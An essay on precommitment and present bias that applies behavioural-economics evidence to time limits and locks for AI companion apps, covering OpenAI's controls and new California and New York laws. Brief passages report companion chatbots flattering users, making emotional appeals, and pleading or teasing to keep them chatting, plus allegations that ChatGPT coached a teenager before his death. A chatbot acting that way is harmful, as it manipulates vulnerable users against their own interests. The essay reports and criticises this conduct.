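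Precommitment differs from ordinary planning, in which people try to give their future selves what they will want. A traveller who expects to want a late film normally asks for a hotel room with a television. The economist Thomas Schelling asked for a room without one because he knew he would want to watch. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he described this as now preferring to frustrate his later preferences.

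*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out a stricter definition by the social theorist Jon Elster. People commit themselves when they act now to limit their later options, and when doing this is easier than making the right choice later without help. *Ulysses Revisited* (Elster, 2000) lists several ways to do it: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or avoiding finding out that it exists. The woman in Buffalo could delete the app, stake money on staying off it, add a wait before it opens, or turn off the notifications that tell her the companion has written.

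Verbeek objects that Elster leaves no role for simply deciding. If a user has good reason to distrust her judgement at midnight, he argues, then a decision she made at breakfast is itself a reason to stop, even if nothing enforces it. His argument may show that carrying on would be irrational, but she could still do it, and Verbeek accepts that people can depart from their plans.

A soft commitment only states a goal or is easy to override, while a hard one blocks or penalises the later choice. The softest kind is a decision that nothing enforces. People set both soft and hard commitments for themselves, whereas somebody else sets a third-party limit.

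| Type of limit | What happens at breakfast | What she can do at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Soft commitment | She sets an alert for eleven | Dismiss it and carry on |
| Hard commitment with a penalty | She gives a friend $50 to keep if she chats after eleven | Carry on and lose $50 |
| Hard commitment that blocks | She sets a lock that nobody can lift before morning | Nothing, on that app |
| Third-party limit | She does nothing, because the company closes the app at eleven | Nothing, on that app |

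The last two limits feel the same at midnight, and people can easily pass off one as the other. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too stark but close to the truth. Ulysses bound himself by having his crew tie him to the mast, but he also restricted his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

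The law does little to help people bind themselves. Schelling pointed out that a health resort in America can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if she begged it beforehand to refuse. A promise must be made to someone else, who can then release the person who made it. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, adds that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the other party's loss. If the woman in Buffalo merely promised her friend $50, the friend would probably never collect it. Workable penalties therefore usually require paying the money in advance.

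### Why a true warning may change nothing

Laibson's work also explains why anyone would want such a penalty. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) describes a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, then the same choice with both massages a week later. Someone with present bias may choose the shorter massage for today but the longer one for next week, although the extra wait is an hour in both cases.

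In his model, the value of a choice today is

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gains or loses now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are later gains and losses. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary discounting, which reduces value a little more with each period of delay. Over a single night it makes almost no difference, so it can be set to 1. The factor β (beta) represents present bias. When β is below 1, it shrinks all later gains and losses by the same proportion, whether they come tomorrow or next year.

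Suppose β is 0.5 for the woman in Buffalo. Another hour with her companion is worth 6 units to her now but will leave her 10 units worse off tomorrow, because she'll be tired and have a bad day at work.

| When she decides | Calculation | Value of continuing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At midnight | 6 − 0.5 × 10 | 1 | Continue |
| The day before | 0.5 × (6 − 10) | −2 | Stop, and set a limit if she needs one |

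The facts are the same in both rows. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the person's choice depends on which is larger. At midnight the pleasure is immediate, so β shrinks only the harm.

Now suppose she thought the cost was 8 until she read a notice correctly stating that it is 10. She understands and believes the notice. Continuing was worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her before she read it and is worth 6 − 5 = 1 afterwards, so she carries on, even though she has given the new information its full weight by her own standards. The notice would stop her only if it convinced her that the cost was above 12, which is false.

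A penalty can make her stop when the notice can't. If carrying on means she will lose more than 2 extra tomorrow, the total cost rises above 12 and she stops. If she has to pay the penalty immediately, β doesn't discount it, so any penalty above 1 is enough.

Warnings can still help in this model. The day before, she wants to stop if she believes the cost is above 6. If she had believed it was only 4, she would have planned to stay up, and the same accurate notice, given then, would have been a reason to set a lock. The notice fails at midnight because her estimate of the cost is below 12 both before and after she reads it. Someone who already believed the cost was 11 would stop on learning it was 13. The example therefore supports warning people while they can still set a limit, but it gives no general estimate of how many midnight warnings fail.

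The model contains no hot state either. Her β is the same at breakfast as at midnight, so a calm user could ignore a true warning for the same reason. Loneliness makes the conversation worth more to her. If it is worth 8 instead of 6, the cost has to exceed 16 before she stops, and the penalty has to exceed 6.

Whether she sets a limit depends on whether she knows this about herself. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive people, who don't. A naive user expects to follow her plan, so she sees no need for a limit. Even when she does want one, she may put off arranging it. Setting up a lock takes effort now and the benefit comes later, so present bias makes her prefer to do it tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the same delay among people who mean to sort out their retirement savings.

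### Smokers who staked their own money

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a hard commitment with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered some of them an account that paid no interest. Clients could deposit money but not withdraw it for six months, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. The average client deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

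Only 83 of the 781 people who received the offer (11%) signed up. Take-up was 12% when the bank sent someone to collect deposits each week and 4% when clients had to visit a branch.

A year after the offer, the researchers gave everyone a surprise test with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't, depending on what the researchers assumed about people they could not test. Only 9% to 15% of the comparison group passed, so the offer increased quitting by more than a third. The effect was still present six months after the contract ended.

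These figures contain a puzzle. An increase of 3.4 points among 781 people is about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of those who signed the contract passed the test at twelve months. Even if none of the 21 would have quit without it, the contract can't account for the whole effect. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have encouraged some people who turned it down. Chance may also have made the estimate too high. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

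About two-thirds of the people who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. They lost 277 pesos on average, while the people who passed had 1,080 pesos at stake. This might mean that larger stakes work better, or that people who were going to fail stopped paying in. One woman told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking in the go-go bar where she worked. She started again soon after the first year and was smoking about twenty cigarettes a day by the time of the interview.

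### Commitment compared with information

The same trial is one of the few that compare a commitment with a warning. A third group received pocket-sized cards with pictures such as a blackened lung, modelled on Canadian cigarette packs. Everyone in the trial, including the comparison group, got a leaflet about the dangers of smoking and tips on quitting. The cards raised the pass rate at twelve months by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

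The trial doesn't quite show that commitment beat information, because the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (the p-values range from 0.10 to 0.23). The cards were also easier to ignore than the labels in the American pack trial. A year later, 40% of people remembered their card and knew where it was, and 6% were using it to help them avoid smoking.

Scott Halpern and colleagues published a larger comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, with about 2,500 employees of the pharmacy chain CVS and their relatives and friends. In the group given information and free quitting aids, 6.0% stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 10.2% in the groups offered a deposit scheme. Smokers who joined the scheme put down $150 of their own money and could get it back with a further $650 if they quit. This is better evidence that a commitment can do more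 than information, although the $650 was a reward and must explain some of the difference.

A pure reward of $800 did better still, with a quit rate of 15.7%, because more people accepted it. Of those offered the reward scheme, 90% took it, compared with only 14% for the deposit scheme. But Halpern's team estimated that among people who would have accepted either scheme, the quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit. Hard commitments seem to work well, but only for the small minority willing to make them.

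### Paying to stay sober

Rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, wanted commitment much more. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, asked 229 male heavy drinkers to visit an office every evening for three weeks and take a breath test. One group got 60 rupees for coming and another 60 rupees if they were completely sober. A second group got 90 rupees whatever the test showed. A third group chose each week between the sobriety payments and a fixed sum.

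Some of these choices make sense only as precommitments. When the fixed sum was 120 rupees, a man could never earn more by choosing the sobriety payments, but about half chose them anyway. When it was 150, about a third still chose them, although doing so was certain to lose them at least 30 rupees a day, about a tenth of their daily income.

The sobriety payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men drank almost as much as before over the whole day, because they had about one drink fewer before the visit and made up most of it afterwards. The woman in Buffalo could respond to a lock at eleven in the same way, by talking to her companion from eight until eleven or by opening a different app at five past eleven.

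Drinking later still had a benefit. The men who received sobriety payments saved over 50% more at the study office, although they earned and spent about the same. Schilbach suggests that they made better decisions about money because they were sober at the time. By the same reasoning, an evening lock might be worthwhile even if total use stayed the same, as long as it moved conversations away from the hours when she buys upgrades or loses sleep.

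Such strong demand is unusual. Economists have long wondered why people who struggle with self-control buy so few commitments, which Laibson (2018) calls "the commitment puzzle". Take-up in the studies that Schilbach lists runs from 11% of the Philippine smokers to 91% of a group of Kenyan dairy farmers, who could choose to be paid for their milk less often. Price matters a great deal. In one experiment, 59% of American students wanted to restrict their own later choices when doing so was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents.

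Strotz offered a more charitable explanation than naivety. He argued that people keep their options open because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up. A woman who expects a hard week may reasonably refuse to limit her access to the only company she has.

Choosing a commitment doesn't prove self-knowledge either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. They also offered contracts that penalised going too often, which hardly anyone should want. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Some people apparently agree to whatever a researcher offers, so high take-up in a trial can overstate how many users would seek out a lock.

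### Limits on phones and gambling accounts

Screen-time limits are milder than a forfeited deposit, and more people use them. In the trial by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, roughly 2,000 American smartphone users installed an app that measured their phone use. The app let a random half set daily limits on other apps, starting the next day, and most of them did. Over twelve weeks, the half who could set limits used social media and web browsers for 22 minutes a day less than the other half, a reduction of 16%.

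TikTok's default limit for teenagers, by comparison, reduced use by about a minute and a half. The adults had chosen their own limits and volunteered for a study of phone use. Many also had to wait several minutes to override a limit, or could not override it at all. The people and products differed too much to tell which of these features made the difference.

Limits that gamblers set themselves have a weaker record. In a trial of 4,328 online gamblers, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues (2019) prompted some, chosen at random, to set a deposit limit when they registered or around their first deposit. The rest saw no prompt. Over the next 90 days, the prompts had no detectable effect on how much people lost. The gamblers could choose a limit of any size, and a limit far above what someone would otherwise deposit doesn't restrict them.

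Companies can encourage limits that are too loose. In 2021 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, reported that customers of one bookmaker set limits about 45% lower when the menu no longer suggested very large amounts. But people may set loose limits without encouragement. Giné and colleagues describe an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own coursework. The deadlines improved their work, but the students didn't always pick the best dates.

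Self-exclusion is a much stricter form of precommitment. A gambler asks a casino or a national register to refuse her business, usually for months or years, and normally can't withdraw the request early. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos up to ten years earlier. Most gambled less than before and had fewer problems. Yet half of those who tried to enter a casino during the ban got in, so enforcement can't explain all of the improvement. The researchers suspect that the act of enrolling mattered more. People also probably enrol at their worst moment, and many would probably have improved anyway.

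National self-exclusion registers cover more gambling sites, but unlicensed foreign sites don't check them. In a Swedish survey that Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff published in 2020, more than a third of the online gamblers who had used the country's register said they had gambled during the exclusion. AI companions are in one sense even easier to replace, since a user can open a free chatbot in a few taps, although it won't know the user's history or answer in the same voice.

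### Penalties that people end up paying

A commitment that is too weak can leave people worse off than no commitment. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied low-income bank clients in the Philippines who could sign up to save a fixed amount at regular intervals. They chose the plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 27% of those offered the account opened one. On average, the offer raised savings considerably. But 55% of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data best fit the explanation that they chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control.

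The worked example shows how this can happen to someone with a fairly accurate view of herself. Suppose the woman in Buffalo thinks her β is 0.55 when it is really 0.5. She predicts that continuing will be worth 6 − 0.55 × 10 = 0.5 at midnight, so she correctly sees that she needs help. She works out that a penalty of 1 will be enough to stop her, since 6 − 0.55 × 11 is just below zero. At midnight the true value of continuing is 6 − 0.5 × 11 = 0.5, so she keeps talking, loses the sleep and pays the penalty too.

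A completely naive user would not have set a penalty and would have lost only the sleep, while a fully sophisticated one would have set it above 2 and gone to bed. The commitment harms the user in between, who is also a likely customer for it. A company that kept the penalties would have a strong incentive to suggest small ones. The Philippine smokers' forfeited deposits went to charity, which removed that incentive.

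### Seeing the need for a limit while calm

The hot-cold empathy gap causes a similar error even in people who understand their present bias perfectly. If projection bias makes the woman in Buffalo expect at breakfast that the midnight conversation will be worth 4 instead of 6, she predicts a net value of 4 − 5 = −1, so she sets no lock. If she expects it to be worth 5.5, she sets a penalty a little above 1, which is again too small.

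The evidence is mixed on whether she would do better to choose when she is already somewhat lonely. The hungry people picked a less tempting snack, which suggests that she would. But among the rickshaw drivers, the higher a man's blood alcohol was when he made his choice, the less likely he was to choose the sobriety payments. Alcohol may have made the men care less about the next day. Another explanation, from Schilbach, is that the payments worked better for men who were already arriving sober. Loneliness may be more like hunger, which makes a temptation easier to imagine without dulling the mind, but nobody seems to have tested this.

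People appear more likely to choose a limit after they have experienced one. At the end of the Chennai study, men who had been receiving sobriety payments were about 14 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to choose these payments over the largest fixed sum, though the evidence is borderline. A user might learn more about whether she needs a lock from a week's free trial than from a forecast made at breakfast.

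Telling people that they lack self-control is less promising. Carrera and colleagues gave some gym members information that made them more aware of how far their attendance would fall short of their plans, and their demand for commitment contracts fell. Perhaps they realised that they would break the contract and have to pay. If so, the information protected them from a bad deal but didn't get them to the gym.

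A default limit doesn't require insight from users, because it applies unless they remove it. The best-known success is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme in which employees agree now to save part of their future pay rises. Their contributions then go up automatically unless they opt out, which they can do at any time. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported in 2004 that 78% of the employees offered the scheme at one company joined, and most of them never opted out. Those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 13.6% in 40 months.

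TikTok's limit was also a default, and it had almost no effect. One difference is when people face the choice to opt out. A saver has to fill in a form to get slightly more money next month, while a teenager only has to enter a code when the limit interrupts to see the next video. This suggests that a default lock on a companion app would do little if the user could lift it as soon as it closed the conversation.

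Save More Tomorrow also starts later, which makes it easier to accept. Strotz noticed how often people say "I resolve, starting next", and he trusted their judgement about periods that don't begin soon. In the worked example, a user who is already chatting would turn down a lock that starts tonight, since stopping is worth −1 to her, but she would accept one that starts tomorrow, because she gives up nothing until then.

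The same arithmetic supports making people wait before they raise a limit. British gambling companies must let customers lower their limits at once but delay increases by 24 hours. At midnight, the woman in Buffalo would want to lift tonight's lock. If her request took effect only tomorrow night, she would value the change at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and leave the lock alone. Her loneliness might lead her to overvalue tomorrow's conversation, but she would ask for the change only if she believed the conversation was worth more than 10. Changes in the Allcott trial also took effect the next day, but this delay applied to every participant with limits, so we can't tell from the trial how much it contributed.

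Prompts after a regretted episode have the least evidence behind them. An app could ask a user to set a limit the morning after a late night, when she has a fresh reason to, but judging by the ice-water experiments, she may just blame her willpower. A record such as "You planned to stop at 11 on four nights last week and stopped after 1 on three of them" may correct this better than a question would, because it relies less on her memory and mood. Researchers could randomize whether users get such messages the next morning or a few days later, then compare how many users set limits, how strict the limits were, and whether users kept them.

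### Psychiatric self-binding

Some people with severe mental illness have made this kind of choice about much higher stakes. While well, they use a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, to ask clinicians to treat or detain them in a future episode, even if they object at the time. Schelling observed in 1982 that American law did not let people commit themselves in advance to an institution that could hold them. The Netherlands has given such directives legal force since 2008.

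Bipolar disorder can cause episodes of mania in which people spend their savings or wreck relationships while feeling perfectly well. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people in the United Kingdom with the disorder, and 82% endorsed self-binding directives. Many of them explained that their thinking becomes distorted in ways they recognise from earlier episodes. A small minority rejected the idea, most of them for practical or ethical reasons, such as doubt that clinicians would follow the directive properly.

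These people seem to have largely escaped the empathy gap, since they foresee that they will refuse help and want others to overrule them. Repeated experience probably explains some of this, though women who had given birth before still changed their minds about anaesthesia. A manic episode also leaves evidence that is hard to explain away, such as debts, hospital records and relatives who saw it, while a late night with a companion app leaves only tiredness and a chat log. And a survey of what people approve of doesn't show how many would sign a directive or whether they would be glad of it afterwards.

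No randomised trial appears to have tested self-binding directives. The closest evidence is on crisis plans, which record patients' wishes for future treatment but aren't binding. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) combined five trials with about 1,100 people and found that these plans reduced compulsory admissions by about a quarter. So a soft commitment can change what happens in a crisis when other people know about it and can act on it.

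A directive also depends on someone judging whether the episode it describes has begun. Clinicians can examine the patient, talk to her family and wait a day if they are unsure. A companion app's lock goes by the clock, so it shuts the user out at eleven every night, including the night of a funeral.

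## Advance limits for AI companion users, and whose choice should bind

The woman in Buffalo would have trouble finding an AI company that offers the lock she wants. OpenAI gives adult ChatGPT users reminders and settings that they can reverse at once. It lets parents schedule lockouts for teenagers, but doesn't let adults schedule their own. California and New York will impose firmer limits from 2027, but for minors.

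### The tools on offer

A limit helps only if it still holds when she wants to undo it, so the last column of the table matters most.

| Tool | Who sets it | When | Who can undo it at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder in ChatGPT | OpenAI | During a long session | The user, by dismissing it |
| Memory and notification settings | The user | At any time | The user |
| App timer built into a phone | The user | In advance | The user, unless someone else holds the passcode |
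| Trusted Contact in ChatGPT | The user | In advance | The user |
| Quiet hours in ChatGPT | A parent | In advance | The parent, or the teenager by unlinking the accounts |
| Time limits under California's new law | The state | In advance, from July 2027 | A parent |
| Digital advance statement (a proposal) | The user, perhaps with a clinician | While well | Undecided |

Quiet hours are the closest thing to a lock. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, they block a teenager's access during hours a parent chooses, and they are off until the parent schedules them. The teenager can't change the schedule but can unlink the two accounts at any time, in which case OpenAI tells the parent. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that teenagers can set quiet hours too, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for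 Teens* (2026) says only parents can. It says teenagers can schedule "study hours", which change how ChatGPT helps with homework but don't block access.

A teenager could still use quiet hours to bind herself by inviting a parent to link accounts and asking for a lock at eleven. She would then need to have an awkward conversation with her parent to undo it. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the schedules stop working at that age, although she may be able to accept a new invitation from her parent. It describes no lock that an adult can set alone.

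An adult can instead set a limit on her phone. Apple's Screen Time, for example, lets her put a daily limit on any app, but by default she can tap a button to ignore it. If her sister chooses the passcode and keeps it secret, the soft commitment becomes a fairly hard one, at least on that phone.

Companies have some reason to leave advance limits to others. When OpenAI introduced break reminders, 9to5Mac (2025) reported that the company measured success by return visits, not by how long people stayed. That is better than rewarding long sessions, but a user who comes back at midnight every night would still count as a success. Character.AI took a stricter line with minors in November 2025, when it stopped letting them have open-ended conversations with its characters.

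Trusted Contact is the only tool here that adults choose in advance and that brings in another person. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, an adult names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short alert with no transcript.

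OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a very soft commitment, since the user can remove the contact in settings at any time. It may still hold, because someone in crisis is unlikely to think of changing her settings first. The crisis plans that reduced compulsory psychiatric admissions were not binding either, and they also relied on other people. But OpenAI has published no results for Trusted Contact, and a user who knows that certain words will alert her sister may stop typing them. The tool also does nothing for someone who is lonely late at night, night after night, but not in crisis.

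In *Delusions by design?* (2025), a paper on chatbots and psychosis, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues suggested, among other measures, a "digital advance statement", which is closer to a psychiatric self-binding directive. A person with a history of psychosis tells the chatbot, while well, how to respond if the illness returns. She might list the beliefs that took hold last time and ask the chatbot to stop discussing them and to urge her to ring her nurse. The chatbot would have to remember the statement for months, recognise an episode from text alone, and keep following the instructions after she came to believe they were part of a plot. The hardest question is whether she could cancel the statement in that condition, and a designer would have to answer it before writing any code.

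Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these tools with AI companion users. The evidence that self-chosen limits reduce phone use comes mostly from studies of social media, where users don't get messages asking why they are leaving.

### California's time limits and New York's banned behaviours

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the law say he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". NBC Palm Springs reported that OpenAI has disputed such allegations by families.

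The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to operators that allow users under 18. From 1 July 2027, they must limit each child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. They must also switch off push notifications and stop the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations, though users aged 16 and over may reopen a stored conversation if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Only a parent can change these defaults, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

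The last rule stops a child from getting past the limit by typing a code, the loophole that made TikTok's limit so weak. But she can still spend two hours on one company's app and then open another's, because each operator counts only time on its own chatbots. The rule also leaves a teenager whose parents are absent, uninterested or the source of her trouble with no one to adjust the settings.

Adam's Law also repeals the three-hour break reminder for minors. Operators must instead provide "usage reminders" and periodically tell minors, in language suited to children, that they are talking to an AI. The law sets no interval. Because sessions are capped at an hour, the three-hour reminder would seldom have appeared.

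Eichen and Leong note that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin six months later. The section that removes the old reminder has no such delay, so from January to June California will apparently require neither the reminder nor the time limits, although operators may choose to keep the reminder.

The law will also affect some adults. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give all of them the children's protections, and can't relax the time limits for a user until it actually knows that user is an adult. If the woman in Buffalo moved to San Francisco and chose an app from such an operator, it would cut her off after an hour whether or not she wanted a limit.

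New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, restricts how chatbots behave but sets no time limits. The version that the legislature passed, published by the New York State Senate, lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not use personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul promised an end to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

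A fifteen-year-old in New York could legally talk to a chatbot all night, but the chatbot would be rather impersonal. In California she would reach a time limit, though the chatbot also couldn't claim to have emotions, simulate romantic interest or discourage her from taking breaks. New York's approach removes the messages that may create the urge to keep talking late at night, whereas a time limit only interrupts it. But New York's approach is also vague. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

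The memory rule could also prevent a useful precommitment. Suppose a 17-year-old who has recovered from a psychotic episode tells a chatbot which of her beliefs to be wary of. Taken literally, New York's law would stop the chatbot from using that information the next day. California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

Neither law is precommitment by the user, because the child never chose the limit. Under Adam's Law, she couldn't remove it even after calm reflection. The legislature restricts the company, and in California a parent then decides how strictly the company limits the child. Defenders therefore can't use the usual argument for honouring a limit, that the user asked for it herself. They have to argue that the limit is good for her, or that a fifteen-year-old isn't yet competent to choose. Those may be good arguments, but they wouldn't justify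 treating a 45-year-old the same way.

### Why the calm choice may be wrong

An adult who sets her own lock on a companion app has asked for it. If we hold her to it for that reason at midnight, when she wants to undo it, we are assuming that the choice she made when calm is the better one. The reasons to think so are that at breakfast she can think about next week, no one is flattering her, and she is the one who has to get up and go to work.

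The childbirth study complicates this view. Most of the women planned to avoid anaesthesia and changed their minds in labour, but when Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked them again a month after the birth, their preferences tended to move back towards avoiding it. This later preference may be weak evidence for following the original plan. The women were calm again both times they favoured avoiding anaesthesia, and people are poor at remembering how pain felt, so both answers may contain the same mistake. A month after the birth, they could also favour avoiding anaesthesia without having to endure the pain.

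The change of mind doesn't show which choice was right. Pain might have made her abandon a considered aim, such as staying alert for the birth. Or she may have made the plan without grasping what labour would be like, and corrected it when she found out. Relief from severe pain is a real benefit, and the woman in labour is the only one of the three who knows how large it is. Doctors generally follow the request she makes in labour, as long as she still understands her situation.

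A lonely user may be in the same position. The empathy gap can lead her to accept a lock that is too strict, because she doesn't foresee how much she will need what it blocks.

The earlier examples show how. Suppose again that a late chat is worth 2 to the woman in Buffalo when she is calm. At breakfast, projection bias makes her forecast its value as the average of her calm and midnight values. At midnight, present bias makes her count the next day's harm at half. On an ordinary night, the chat is worth 6 to her at midnight and does 10 in harm the next day. On the night of a funeral, it is worth 10, and it does only 7 in harm because she has taken the next day off.

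| | Ordinary night | Night of the funeral |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of the chat, as predicted at breakfast | 4 − 10 = −6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Net value, as felt at midnight | 6 − 5 = 1 | 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 |
| Net value with nothing misjudged | 6 − 10 = −4 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

At breakfast she would choose to lock the app on both nights, but at midnight she would choose to talk on both. The lock leaves her better off by 4 on the ordinary night and worse off by 3 on the night of the funeral, so a rule that always follows her breakfast choice, or always her midnight choice, will sometimes hurt her.

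These numbers are invented, and the bottom row depends on the moral assumption that comfort felt at midnight counts for as much as it seems to at the time. Someone who thinks of the companion as a drug would count that comfort for less. The satisfaction of a cigarette is partly relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes caused, and some of the comfort a dependent user gets from a companion could be similar, but it can't be for a bereaved woman in her first week with the app.

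### Elster and Parfit

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster treated binding oneself as the rational course for someone who knows that she will not be fully rational later. On this view, a limit that a user sets at breakfast should bind her at midnight when passion or weakness of will would make her act against her own judgement, but not just because she set it first.

Elster later became more doubtful that people are calm when they bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* he objected that people usually write constitutions in times of upheaval, when passions run high, so the common saying that a nation binds itself while sober against the day when it is drunk may have the two states reversed. Companion users can also set limits while upset. A user who bans herself from her companion for a year, on the morning after a conversation that embarrassed her, is acting out of shame, which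 is also a hot state. A designer who treats every morning decision as calm will miss this.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. A person may be so weakly connected to their self in forty years that they should think of that future self more as they think of someone else. On this view, great imprudence starts to look morally wrong, because a boy who takes up smoking, knowing that it may kill him decades later, harms someone who has no say.

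In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document giving it away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought that she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and that the older man couldn't release her from it.

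The sister of the woman in Buffalo is not in the same position as the nobleman's wife, because the nobleman's case depends on the decades between the promise and the request, during which he loses his ideals. A person's psychological connection between breakfast and midnight is about as strong as it ever is, so Parfit's theory gives little reason to treat the woman at those two times as different people. To the extent that it does, it gives reason to protect both, since chatting until three would harm tomorrow's self and an unbreakable lock could harm tonight's.

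Parfit also discussed a man who in his youth wanted above all to be a poet and no longer does. Most people think his old wish gives him little reason to write poems now. The user's breakfast wish to stop is different because it comes back, even though she no longer has it at midnight. When the alarm goes off, she'll wish she had slept, as she has wished on most mornings. A preference that returns whenever she is calm should count for more than one she has outgrown, though perhaps her midnight preference also returns whenever she is lonely.

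### A user locked out in distress

These arguments matter most for a user whose companion is her main source of support. No study seems to have measured what happens when a lock she set in advance shuts that user out while she is distressed. The closest evidence comes from users who lost a companion for good. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users' posts about Replika showed markedly more distress after the company removed erotic role-play in 2023 and companions seemed to turn cold. Jaime Banks surveyed people whose companion app, Soulmate, shut down the same year. Some grieved as if a person had died, while others hardly minded.

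Those losses were permanent and nobody chose them, so a lock that opens at seven probably does less harm. The blocked conversation may also help less than it seems to, since a month of talking to a warm AI improved people's mood only slightly and had no detectable effect on their wellbeing. But most participants in that trial were not in distress, and the average result is weak evidence of how much a conversation would help on the worst night of someone's year.

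One reply is to make a limit stricter when its mistakes are easier to reverse. A blocked purchase does little harm, because she can buy the upgrade tomorrow if she still wants it. American law already gives people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. Locking her out of a conversation is riskier, because she can recover from a night without sleep but may not recover from a night alone with suicidal thoughts. This suggests a hard lock on spending and a softer one on conversation.

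A waiting period is another option, and it could work better than either a lock or no lock. In the worked example, suppose she can override the lock by waiting ten minutes, and the wait irritates her enough to subtract 3 from the value of continuing. On the ordinary night continuing is worth only 1 to her, so she goes to bed. On the night of the funeral it is worth 6.5, so she waits and then talks. The wait stops her only on the ordinary night, whereas each of her selves would have treated both nights the same way.

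Whether she sits through the wait depends on how badly she wants to talk, though, which is different from how much good it will do her. A deeply dependent user would sit through it every night. Delaying all changes until the next day, as British gambling companies must do when customers raise their limits, would leave her without the companion on the night of the funeral.

Crisis exceptions work only if someone recognises the crisis. If the app takes the user's word, she can get past the limit by claiming to be desperate, and may learn to describe herself that way. If software decides, it will miss people who write little or joke about how they feel. The time limits in Adam's Law have no exception for a child in distress. Operators must refer her to a crisis service, and if they see a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, they must also alert a linked parent or connect her directly to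 a crisis line. But a child who runs out of time before she says anything alarming will not trigger these duties.

### One design, from setup to a bad night

A companion app could combine these replies in the following way.

| When | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning | The app shows her that she stopped later than planned on three nights, and offers a week's free trial of a lock | Drinkers in Chennai chose commitment somewhat more often after experiencing it; showing her the record is conjecture |
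| A minute later | She types in her own stopping time, with no suggested figures | A bookmaker's customers set lower limits without large suggested amounts |
| Then | She writes herself a note and adds her sister's number | Crisis plans worked when other people could act on them; nobody has tried this for loneliness |
| From Monday | She can tighten the lock at once, but loosening it takes effect the next day | The theory of present bias, and gambling rules; no trial has isolated the delay |
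| 10.50 p.m. | The companion mentions that ten minutes are left, and may not plead or tease | Pleading and teasing prolonged chats in an experiment; the ten minutes are conjecture |
| 11 p.m. | Conversation closes, and purchases close until noon | Evidence that people in hot states overestimate later wants, none of it from companion apps |
| If she comes back | She sees her note, her sister's number and a crisis line, and can talk for twenty minutes after a ten-minute wait | Longer waits kept gamblers away; the effect on distressed people is unknown |
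| If she mentions suicide before the lock or after the wait | The time limit lifts and the app connects her to a crisis line | The law requires a referral; lifting the limit is conjecture |

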